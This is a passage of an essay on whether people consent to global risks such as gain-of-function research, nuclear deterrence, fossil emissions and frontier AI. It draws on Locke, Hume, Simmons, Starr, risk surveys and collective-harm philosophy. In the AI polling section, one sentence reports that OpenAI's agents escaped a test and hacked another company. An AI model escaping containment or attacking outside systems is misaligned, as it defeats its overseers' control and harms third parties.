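Virologists object most to the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, suspects the policy is meant to discourage all research on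 infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Gronvall's suspicion about motives is hard to test, but the practical worry is reasonable. People who track outbreaks want to know which changes would help a virus spread or escape a vaccine, and some experiments that could identify those changes might also produce such a virus. The 2017 framework expressly exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The new policy says that it does not prohibit essential medical products, but it has no similar exemption for surveillance. NIH had to make ten exceptions during the earlier pause, so a broad rule will probably stop some useful work.

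Wain-Hobson calls the society's warning nonsense because most of the seven outcomes appeared in a National Academies report in 2004. Microbiologists have therefore had time to get used to the categories, but the 2004 report proposed them to identify experiments that needed review, and the government is now using them to decide which experiments to ban. His better argument is that researchers can foresee the results of their experiments better than officials can, so they should have to assess the danger before they apply for funding.

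Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. He and the virologists at least agree that its wording leaves much undecided.

### Private money and other countries

NIH has shown that a funder can stop gain-of-function research quickly, without proof that it has ever caused a pandemic. A funder has much less power over work it does not pay for. In 2022 Boston University said it had not needed NIH's permission for experiments on a hybrid coronavirus, because the university had paid for them itself.

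The 2026 policy closes only part of this gap. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must now report dangerous gain-of-function work that others fund, and the government urges them to stop it. The government only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, though refusal may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. Private laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens must still register under separate laws. The 2025 order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, as the CITI Program notes, but in July 2026 the government was still assigning the question to a working group.

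Governments could regulate such research whoever pays for it. Canada, for example, requires a licence for work with most human pathogens, including in private laboratories. But no country can regulate research elsewhere. Fouchier works in the Netherlands, whose government required him to obtain an export licence before he published his 2012 paper. An American ban affects a Dutch laboratory only if the laboratory wants American money or partners. The United States has called on other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research, and Wain-Hobson tells Europeans that it is their turn, but neither appeal is binding.

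### Whom the decision-makers consulted

The people who made these decisions mostly consulted scientists, officials and sometimes the American public. NIH is now replacing the guidelines it wrote after Asilomar. Before drafting the new ones, it held six regional listening sessions and invited comments from anyone, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The July 2026 policy mentions no comparable consultation. It requires the national review board to include ethics experts, and encourages but does not require institutions to put local residents on their own committees. People in other countries have no representative at either stage.

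Wain-Hobson quotes a newspaper article in which Bhattacharya says that researchers will now take as much care as the physicist Enrico Fermi did. Before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, Fermi calculated whether it might blow up the city, and went ahead once he put the chance at zero. Fermi's caution is worth imitating, but the project was secret, so the people of Chicago could not object or ask anyone else to check his calculation.

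Nobody has asked the world's population whether gain-of-function research should stop, either. A Zambian farmer could die in a pandemic that began in an American laboratory, or in a natural one that the laboratory might have helped prevent. Officials have so far weighed these two dangers without consulting her, although she has an interest in how they do it.

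## Whether people's behaviour shows that they accept imposed risk

Some defenders of imposed risks think there is no need to ask people for consent, because people already accept the risks by living in nuclear-armed countries, filling their cars with petrol and using chatbots. Philosophers have long argued about when conduct amounts to consent. Economists and engineers have tried to use accident records, wages and spending to measure how much risk people accept.

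### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that governments need the consent of the people they govern. Few people swear allegiance, so he relied on tacit consent. He thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or merely travels on its roads has consented to obey its laws.

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume argued that staying aboard does not show that the man consents to the captain's authority.

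Global risks leave people even less choice. Hume's peasant might conceivably save enough to emigrate, but nobody can escape the effects of fossil emissions by emigrating, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. An American could escape her government by moving to Zambia and still face famine there after a large nuclear war.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, adds the objection that Locke's rule, which treats residence as consent, implies that people consent to every government they live under, including the worst tyranny. Similarly, if carrying on with life counted as accepting global risks, humanity would have consented to each one as soon as somebody imposed it, even in secret.

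### When silence counts as agreement

Simmons still thinks that tacit consent exists. In his example, a chairman proposes moving next week's board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. The members stay silent, and everyone understands that they have agreed. Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence this way:

1. The person knows that the situation calls for her consent.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
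3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

Dissenters' silence would not count as consent if a chairman had told them to object by cutting off an arm, but it would if they were only nervous about speaking to him.

Most adults in nuclear-armed states know that the weapons exist, and those in democracies can protest easily and safely. But no government has told its citizens that it will treat their silence as consent to deterrence, or given them a deadline for objecting. So the first three conditions fail even in those democracies, where the last two hold. Someone in Zambia, which has no nuclear weapons, has nobody to whom she could usefully object.

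Burning fuel looks more like a choice. A city driver with a good bus service could give up her car without much hardship, though a rural worker might lose her job. But buying petrol is not recognised as agreeing to anything beyond the purchase. If the city driver stopped driving, she would still be exposed to everyone else's emissions, so she has almost no reason to stop for her own safety. Her driving therefore reveals little about whether she finds the total risk acceptable.

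Simmons does give defenders a fallback argument, though it rests on accepting benefits rather than on consent. Someone who chooses to join a baseball game and benefits from it may be bound by the umpire's decisions even if she never agreed to them. Judge Alsup relied on a similar idea when he asked whether cities that had benefited from oil could fairly blame its suppliers.

Another way to defend tacit consent is to drop the emphasis on residence. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines it as the absence of active dissent. This lets the evidence vary from case to case, since people protest against some practices and not others. The test is more promising for a state and its own citizens than for a global risk, because a Zambian who doesn't demonstrate against American missiles may only be expecting that a protest would achieve nothing.

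### Starr's factor of a thousand

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use data to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" He looked for revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, not from what they say. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and drawbacks of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, analysts could find the acceptable level of risk in historical records.

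Starr measured risk by deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing, by what the average participant spent on them. For activities whose risks he classed as involuntary, he estimated how much they added to a person's income. The risk people tolerated seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they tolerated about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people seemed to tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

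If this is right, it undermines many appeals to everyday behaviour. Someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of death from a hobby might tolerate only about 1 in 10 million from a power station that benefits her equally. *On Markets for Risk* also observes that we accept, and even seek, risks we would never consider imposing on anyone else.

The figure of 1,000 is much less solid than its fame suggests. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that his involuntary curve depended on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, tolerated risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary activities it rose with the power of 1.8. On these curves the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk changes by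 a factor of

2^(6 − 1.8) ≈ 18

each time the benefit doubles, so no single ratio holds. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave at most about $100. They concluded that any numerical ratio was speculative, though they agreed that choice and personal control matter.

Starr claimed less for his analysis than some of his readers did. The biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote in a newspaper column that Starr was using deaths from fossil-fuel power as a target for nuclear plants, which would have been an argument from precedent. Starr replied in a 1970 letter from UCLA that he had not tried to establish or advocate any standard of acceptable risk. He said he had described the balance society had struck, and he called the analysis approximate and exploratory.

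His averages could also hide who bore a risk. He calculated that the danger of the Vietnam War, averaged over American society, was not much different from the danger of disease, but the young men sent to fight faced a much greater danger.

Starr's argument relies on trial and error, which is its greatest difficulty when applied to global catastrophes. Societies made cars and aircraft safer after people died in them and the survivors demanded changes. Nobody could learn from human extinction, and a large nuclear war might leave few institutions able to correct the mistake. The continued existence of such a risk is therefore no evidence that society has found the right level for it.

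### Asking people whether the risks they live with are acceptable

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in 1978 by asking people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some rated only the benefits to society and others only the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion.

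All the participants then decided whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if greater safety would not be worth the cost, so participants could not ask for no risk at all without considering the cost. In 50% of their judgements, they said that the activity should be safer, in 40% that the risk was acceptable, and in 10% that the activity could be riskier. In most of their judgements, then, participants did not think that society had reached the right balance between safety and cost.

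The researchers did find some support for Starr, in that participants would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, although the correlation was modest. Voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that mattered. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein list familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe among the others. People especially want to reduce and regulate risks that they dread. Nuclear war and a loss of control over AI would probably rank high on dread, so people's tolerance of familiar dangers is a poor guide to how much of these risks they would accept.

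A later replication gave more support to Starr's assumption. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) reported answers from 75 Americans who took a nearly identical survey online in 2013. Respondents called the present risk acceptable in 66.4% of judgements and wanted more safety in 25.8%. The two samples differed, so the change may not reflect a shift in public opinion. Fox-Glassman and Weber think a more likely explanation is that regulation and better technology had made many of the activities safer.

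Even in 2013, participants wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer. Most American adults drive, so people evidently can drive while thinking that the roads are much too dangerous. The sample was small and the exact factors may not be reliable, but the gap between what people do and what they find acceptable is large. The list of activities also left out nuclear arsenals, climate change and research on dangerous pathogens.

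People can quickly stop tolerating a risk when they learn something new about it. Slovic and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but badly damaged the nuclear industry. They suggest that people respond to what an accident reveals about future danger as well as to how many people it kills. If so, people who are calm about a global risk now may not stay calm once they learn more.

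### What a worker's wage can and cannot show

Economists have continued to infer preferences from behaviour, often from wages. Suppose a worker accepts an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The implied value of a statistical life is

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000.

If 10,000 people take such jobs, they receive $10 million between them and one is expected to die each year. The $10 million is an exchange rate between money and small risks, not an amount for which any of the workers would sell her life. Reason's *Dangerous Assignment*, a review of the economist W. Kip Viscusi's *Fatal Tradeoffs*, gives an older estimate of about $6 million.

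Governments use these figures to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost, even for pollution and other risks people did not choose. An AI company might therefore argue that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone costs each person only $10, and that its products benefit each person by more than that.

Higher wages for dangerous work are evidence that workers consent to the risk, because they receive the money and can refuse the job. A Cato Institute article makes a similar assumption when it explains that workers in a fully functioning market earn enough extra to make them willing to bear the risk. People who fear danger most can look for safer work, so the extra pay reflects the preferences of those willing to do the job. A global risk also falls on people who would refuse it for that amount, and it may come with no payment.

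The exchange rate cannot simply be applied to larger risks either. At $10 million per life, the worker should accept a 10% chance of death for $1 million, but many people who take slightly dangerous jobs would refuse. Her wage also covers only a risk to her own life, and if she dies, her children can inherit the money. It doesn't show what payment she would accept for a chance that her children and everyone else will die too.

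If we did apply the rate to everyone, it could count against the company. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would cost each person

0.0038 × $10,000,000 = $38,000,

or about $300 trillion for 8 billion people, which is more than twice the world's annual output. A company could reduce this bill by using lower values for poorer people, because willingness to pay for safety generally rises with wealth. But a Zambian farmer has no less reason to object to being killed because she is poor.

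Some legal scholars think that people who never agreed to a risk deserve more protection than ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives them. Mark Geistfeld argues that their safety should count for more than the ordinary economic interests of those who endanger them. He also argues that cost-benefit rules for accidents undercompensate potential victims for some risks of death.

### "Our use is our consent"

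In a 2024 Vox article, the journalist Sigal Samuel disputed the claim that ChatGPT's popularity proves the public consents to what AI companies are doing. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its release, but Samuel argued that many users know too little about AI's downsides to give informed consent, and that some use it only because they fear falling behind at work. She added that accepting a chatbot does not mean accepting the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would outperform people at most kinds of thinking.

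Samuel's point about ignorance is the weakest of these, if taken alone. Airline passengers seldom know much about engines, but they can still consent to flying because they know that planes sometimes crash. Her point about pressure is stronger. Economists led by Leonardo Bursztyn found in a 2023 experiment that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok temporarily while other students stayed. The same students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. They used TikTok to avoid being left out, so their use of it did not reveal that they would have preferred nobody to use it. Some office workers may feel the same way about AI.

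Using a chatbot differs from accepting AGI, even when users are well informed and under no pressure. A user who clicks "agree" expressly consents to the terms of a service, but not to every system the company may build later. The same general-purpose models now write shopping lists and help to develop their successors, and subscriptions help to pay for this development. A subscriber who knows this may bear some responsibility for the risk, but she cannot consent on behalf of her neighbour, who faces the same danger whether or not he has ever used a chatbot.

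According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they want chatbots at all. A defender can answer that inventors rarely ask permission and that customers decide for themselves whether to buy. Samuel accepts the point about inventors, but points out that the printing press and the telegraph did not threaten to wipe out humanity. A customer who refused to buy AI would still be exposed to such a threat.

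### What votes can show

Defenders have better evidence in elections. Voters are asked for a decision by a known deadline and can usually dissent without penalty, so voting meets Simmons's conditions far better than buying petrol does. Voters in the United States, Britain, France and India have repeatedly elected governments that keep nuclear weapons, and governments that raise fuel prices often lose support. In 1983 the British Labour Party campaigned on giving up Britain's nuclear weapons and suffered one of its worst defeats. But the party had recently split, and the country had just won the Falklands War, so many people voted against Labour for other reasons.

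Referendums test acceptance of risk more directly. In 1962 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by almost two to one. A year later they rejected a proposal to require a popular vote before the army could acquire any. Voters in Washington State turned down a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, although in 2024 they kept a law that makes large emitters pay for permits. Many of these voters probably understood that there was a risk and thought that reducing it would mean giving up too much, so it would be condescending to treat them all as ignorant or helpless.

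Other electorates have chosen differently. In 1987, New Zealanders re-elected a government that had barred nuclear-armed ships from their ports, even though the ban had lost the country its military alliance with the United States. But in several of the states that impose the most risk, citizens cannot replace the government in a free election. These include China, the largest emitter, and Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

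Even a clear majority can consent only for a limited group. Simmons explains that Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau let a majority bind the minority because everyone had supposedly already agreed to form a political community. The people of the world have made no such agreement. Swiss women could not vote in the 1962 referendum, and neither could anyone in the neighbouring countries that a Swiss bomb might have endangered.

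The votes on nuclear arsenals and fossil fuels are still evidence that many citizens tolerate those risks, at least when the alternative is unilateral disarmament or more expensive energy. But frontier AI would bring different benefits and dangers, and no electorate has a comparable record of voting on it. Forty years of voting for parties that keep nuclear weapons does not show what risk a British voter would accept from an AI company's next model.

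## What people say about these risks when asked

Surveys can reach people whose behaviour doesn't show which risks they accept. Nobody can tell what a Zambian farmer thinks of nuclear deterrence from how she shops or votes, but a pollster can ask her. Survey answers need careful reading, because saying yes commits respondents to nothing and many have never thought about the subject before.

### Nuclear weapons: a ban, but not disarming alone

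In summer 2023, Stephen Herzog, J. Luis Rodriguez and Lauren Sukin surveyed more than 27,000 people in 24 countries, including nuclear states, their allies and non-aligned countries. VCDNP's *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* (2025) summarises the results. In every country, between 68% and 85% supported joining the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and 65% of respondents overall thought using them was morally unjustifiable. But only 31% wanted the United States to cut its arsenal unilaterally. Large majorities in every country supported American use of nuclear weapons in response to an attack on an ally, and in about a third of the countries a clear majority wanted their own government to acquire nuclear weapons or build more.

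Herzog explains this by saying that people think in terms of "if/then", not "either/or", so they want disarmament if it is available and rely on the weapons if they feel threatened. That position is coherent and much like Nye's. But a nuclear state that joined the treaty would have to disarm even if its rivals did not, and some respondents may have imagined everyone disarming together. A British poll from January 2021, conducted by Survation for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), suggests this. According to CND, 77% supported a total global ban, but 59% supported Britain signing the treaty.

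The most clearly worded poll, conducted in 2008, asked 19,142 people in 21 countries about an agreement under which every nuclear state would eliminate its weapons on a timetable, with monitoring. Ploughshares' *Worldwide public opinion favors eliminating nuclear weapons* reports that between 62% and 93% were in favour in 20 of the countries. In Pakistan, the exception, 46% were in favour and 41% were opposed.

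Campaigners commissioned most of the polls in allied countries. YouGov surveyed six NATO members for ICAN in late 2020 and found very high support for joining the ban treaty. According to ICAN (2021), most respondents wanted their country to join even if it would be the first NATO member to do so and would face American pressure. These polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed opinion in Europe. ICAN also cites 85% support in Sweden, which has since given up its neutrality and joined NATO. A more recent poll in Australia, another American ally, found two-thirds in favour and 11% against, which leaves nearly a quarter with no clear view (ICAN Australia, *New Poll*).

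Experiments show that the answers also depend on what people have just read. In 2019 Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that about 65% of Americans supported the treaty, but support fell among those who read official arguments against it. In 2017 Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a hypothetical war in which the United States could invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A majority preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly half did when it would kill 2 million. The study surveyed only Americans, not the Iranians who would be bombed.

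### Climate change: one per cent of income

The largest survey devoted to climate change is the Peoples' Climate Vote of 2024, which the UN Development Programme ran with Oxford University and the polling company GeoPoll. Interviewers rang random mobile numbers in 77 countries and spoke to more than 73,000 people in 87 languages. Of those surveyed, 80% wanted their governments to take stronger action, 86% wanted countries to set aside their differences and work together (University of Oxford, 2024), and 72% supported a quick transition away from fossil fuels (Business Standard, 2024). People without a phone, who include many of the poorest, could not take part. A bigger weakness is that respondents could support all three proposals without considering what they would have to give up.

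Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. They added their questions to the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, reaching nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, by phone in rich countries and in person in poor ones. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* reports that 69% would give that much, while 89% wanted more political action. So about a fifth of people want their governments to do more but would not give 1% of their own income.

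The researchers also asked people to guess how many others in their country would contribute. The average guess was 43%, according to Our World in Data. That was 26 points too low, and people guessed too low in every country. Someone who thinks most of her neighbours would refuse may see little point in acting herself. Her neighbours and economists could then take her inaction as acceptance of the risk.

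### Gain-of-function research: thin and contradictory evidence

Much less is known about what people think of dangerous pathogen research, because few people are familiar with it. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) covers a poll of 1,060 likely American voters in May 2026, six years after the start of a pandemic that many Americans blame on a laboratory. Only 15% said they were very familiar with gain-of-function research, while 55% said they were not very familiar with it or not at all familiar.

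*Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 274 Australians and 278 Americans. The survey excluded medical researchers and law enforcement professionals because they might already have strong views. At the start, 77% of participants had not heard of dual-use research, and 36% found engineering influenza viruses acceptable, 28% found it unacceptable and 36% were unsure. After participants read background information and case studies, the share who found it unacceptable rose to 44%. Of the 198 people who had been unsure, 73 now found it unacceptable and 19 found it acceptable.

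The information may have caused this shift, but the choice of information matters. MacIntyre and colleagues call their material factual and non-partisan, but no comparison group read a different selection. A page about vaccines might have moved people the other way. Most participants did not change their answers.

An American poll in 2021 produced almost the opposite result. Schulte, writing for The Hill, reports that 67% of 950 registered voters wanted medical research on viruses to continue "in an attempt to find cures", even if it might create deadlier mutations. The other 33% wanted it to stop, even if vaccines and cures took longer. The poll had no option for people who were unsure, and both answers mentioned medical benefits. Neither poll shows that the public has accepted or rejected this research, because the evidence covers only two rich countries and many of the respondents were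 probably forming an opinion as they answered.

### AI: slower, but not necessarily stopped

Pollsters have asked about AI far more often, at least in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a September 2026 survey by the AP-NORC research centre of 2,140 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the same month, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

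Both polls followed alarming news, including OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. But Americans were already cautious before that. In an Axios Harris poll reported in *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes.

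Public support for stopping AI development depends on what other options people are given. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to ban superintelligence altogether and pause advanced AI until regulators had set rules. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with the bill.

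Quinnipiac University, which has no such campaign, gave people four options that month. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause in a yes-or-no question would therefore probably accept a slowdown instead. Still, 77% of the people Quinnipiac asked wanted developers to slow down or stop, so the discontent the campaigners describe is real.

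The share of people who appear to fear extinction also varies widely with the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll reported by YouGov (2026), only 22% agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. These results are compatible because a person can be very concerned about a 5% chance of extinction while thinking it probably won't happen. So the other 78% in the second poll did not necessarily accept the risk.

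The main American argument for developing AI quickly is competition with China. CBS News found that most people want the United States to stay ahead of China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, however, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, tried to present such trade-offs more systematically in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). It paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each, and majorities in both parties still preferred mandatory safety standards. This is a good design, though the institute itself decided which objections were strongest, and its 1,007 likely voters came from opt-in panels.

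A company cannot easily claim that the public has delegated the decision to it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. But in a CBS News poll in May, two-thirds also said government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure AI is used appropriately (*most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

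Evidence from other countries is less specific. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. In November 2026 Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), 59% said the fears were justified and 31% thought they were exaggerated. Neither question was about what AI companies should be allowed to do.

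### When people learn before they answer

Citizens' assemblies are meant to show what people think after studying a question. Organisers choose members by lottery, let them question experts and advocates, and ask them for joint recommendations. Participants in a deliberative poll also learn and discuss, but they answer the same questions privately before and afterwards, so researchers can measure how much their views changed.

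On climate, citizens' assemblies have often gone further than ordinary voters. In 2017, 80% of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. In 2020, France's 150-member climate convention proposed reducing the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. About three-quarters of people in a poll opposed this, and President Macron declined to take it up. Assembly members may see reasons that other people miss, but they also spend weeks in a group whose purpose is to reduce emissions and may feel they ought to propose something.

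Learning does not always make people more cautious. In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two half-built nuclear power reactors. Support for finishing them rose from about 37% to almost 60% during the process, mostly because undecided people made up their minds. Yet a majority of them wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The Cambridge residents who studied DNA experiments in 1976 also let the research go ahead, with conditions. MacIntyre's participants, by contrast, became more hostile after reading on their own. The residents could require extra precautions, while MacIntyre's participants could only judge the research as described. This difference supports Hansson's view that people should help to shape a project, not just accept or refuse it.

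Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in 2023, sponsored by Meta, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally became somewhat more positive about AI. But they were discussing how chatbots should behave, so their answers do not show that informed people would accept a risk of extinction.

The Global Assembly of 2021 came closest to consulting the whole world. Its organisers chose 100 people by a lottery weighted by population. The Zambian farmer had about a one in 80 million chance of being chosen. The members discussed the climate crisis online, and no government had to follow their advice.

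### Why people say one thing and do another

People who tell pollsters they want climate action often vote against higher fuel prices, and many who want AI to slow down use chatbots. Economists who trust revealed preferences think behaviour is better evidence than survey answers because people bear the consequences of what they do. A respondent can promise 1% of her income to please the interviewer, or because she won't have to pay it.

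Those who trust the surveys answer that drivers who keep their cars, like the students who stayed on TikTok, are each choosing alone, whereas pollsters ask people what they would do as part of a general effort. The supplement to Andre's study, *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), also offers some evidence that people mean what they tell pollsters. It compares what 2,000 Americans said with how much real money they donated to a climate charity, and those who said they would contribute gave more on average. However, the researchers had supplied the money, and giving that away is easier than paying a tax.

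Referendums are a useful check on surveys because a new tax applies to everybody in the state. Washington's voters rejected a carbon tax and a carbon fee, so surveys probably overstate how much people will pay when the cost is concrete. But voters may also have been reluctant to act while most other places did not, since Washington produces a tiny share of the world's emissions. Polls are therefore better evidence that people object to a risk than of what they would give up to reduce it.

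### What a majority can settle

If most people say a practice should be slowed, scaled back or banned, it is hard to argue that they accept it as it is. They may still tolerate it, as many respondents to the 2023 nuclear survey seemed to tolerate the American arsenal.

Majority approval of a risk does not mean that everyone exposed to it consents. Even if 67% of humanity agreed with the American voters who wanted virus research to continue, more than 2.6 billion people would not, and they would still be exposed to the risk. The people asked may also not be the ones in most danger, as in the Iranian experiment.

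An AI company could reply that a majority who want to slow AI down have no right to impose that choice on everyone else either. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover has a strong interest in faster progress. That is a reason to give her a say in the decision, but it does not show that her neighbours have accepted the danger.

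## Risks with many authors and risks with few

An American who drives for pleasure and a president who keeps nuclear missiles on alert both endanger a farmer in Zambia. The driver is one of more than a billion people who burn fuel, while the president is one of nine leaders with nuclear weapons. If people are less responsible for a risk when many others also contribute to it, we could excuse the driver and still condemn the president. An AI company that cited fossil emissions as a precedent would then have to show that it is more like the driver than the president.

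### Whether a Sunday drive harms anyone

In *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) argues that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. He imagines driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday for fun. Climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive could not cause it alone.

An act can still do harm when other people's acts are already enough to cause that harm. Suppose three people can push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in harms the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while the Sunday driver does neither. He compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

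In lecture notes on *It's Not My Fault*, a philosophy teacher makes the good objection that the sixth person is still responsible if he knows the passenger will die, even if he is pushing only for the exercise. The teacher also worries that the argument would excuse people from politics. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks our real obligation is "to get governments to do their job" (quoted in Freiman 2024), but one letter to a senator is about as unlikely to change the climate as one drive.

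In a later paper that Vance (2025) quotes, Sinnott-Armstrong and Ewan Kingston argue that climate harm is emergent. They think one car's exhaust does not cause even a small part of a dangerous heatwave, just as a single molecule of oil is not slightly slimy and plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a man is bald. But "bald" is a vague word, and whether someone has died is usually not vague. If a billion drives together kill people who would otherwise have lived, at least some of those drives must make a difference.

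### Parfit's torturers and Kagan's chickens

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers. Each used to turn up the electric current on one victim a thousand times, in steps too small for the victim to feel. Now each presses a button that turns up the current on all thousand victims by one step. The victims end up in the same agony as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

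Sinnott-Armstrong rejects this kind of principle. If everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, he sees nothing wrong with talking just as loudly, since the noise will be there anyway. The torturers, unlike the passengers, intend to hurt people, and they do much worse harm. Climate change does grave harm, like the torture, but without malice, like the airport noise, so intuitions about these two cases do not settle what to think of the driver.

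Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) avoids relying on them. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy one chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers a new crate. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

Kagan thinks the torture works the same way. If the victim is comfortable at the start and in agony at the end, there must be at least one step after which he would give a different answer about how he feels.

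More generally, if *N* similar acts together cause *D* deaths, their separate effects must add up to *D*, so the average effect is *D*/*N*. Someone who has no idea whether her act is one of the harmful ones should use that average. Budolfson argues against Broome and Parfit as well as Sinnott-Armstrong, and defends the view that nobody is required to make a sacrifice she knows is futile. Elsewhere he points out that shops waste a lot of food, and that a customer may know this slack will almost certainly keep her purchase from having any effect. This is a fair reply about chickens but a less persuasive one about carbon dioxide, because warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, with no comparable slack to offset a driver's exhaust.

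### What one person's emissions do

John Broome argues in *Against Denialism* (2019) that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. In *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021), he puts the total loss of life from one typical American's emissions at six or seven years if governments do very little about climate change, and at about half a year if they act with moderate strength. He calls the estimate very tentative.

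Bressler's work on deaths from heat allows a rough check. His model predicts 226 extra deaths by 2100 for every million tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, a rate that the campaign group Global Witness applies to oil companies. Bressler puts an average American's lifetime emissions at about 1,270 tonnes, which gives

1,270 × 226/1,000,000 ≈ 0.29 deaths.

If each victim lost ten years of life, that would come to about three years, between Broome's two figures. Bressler's rate assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, more than current policies are likely to cause, so the true number of heat deaths may well be lower.

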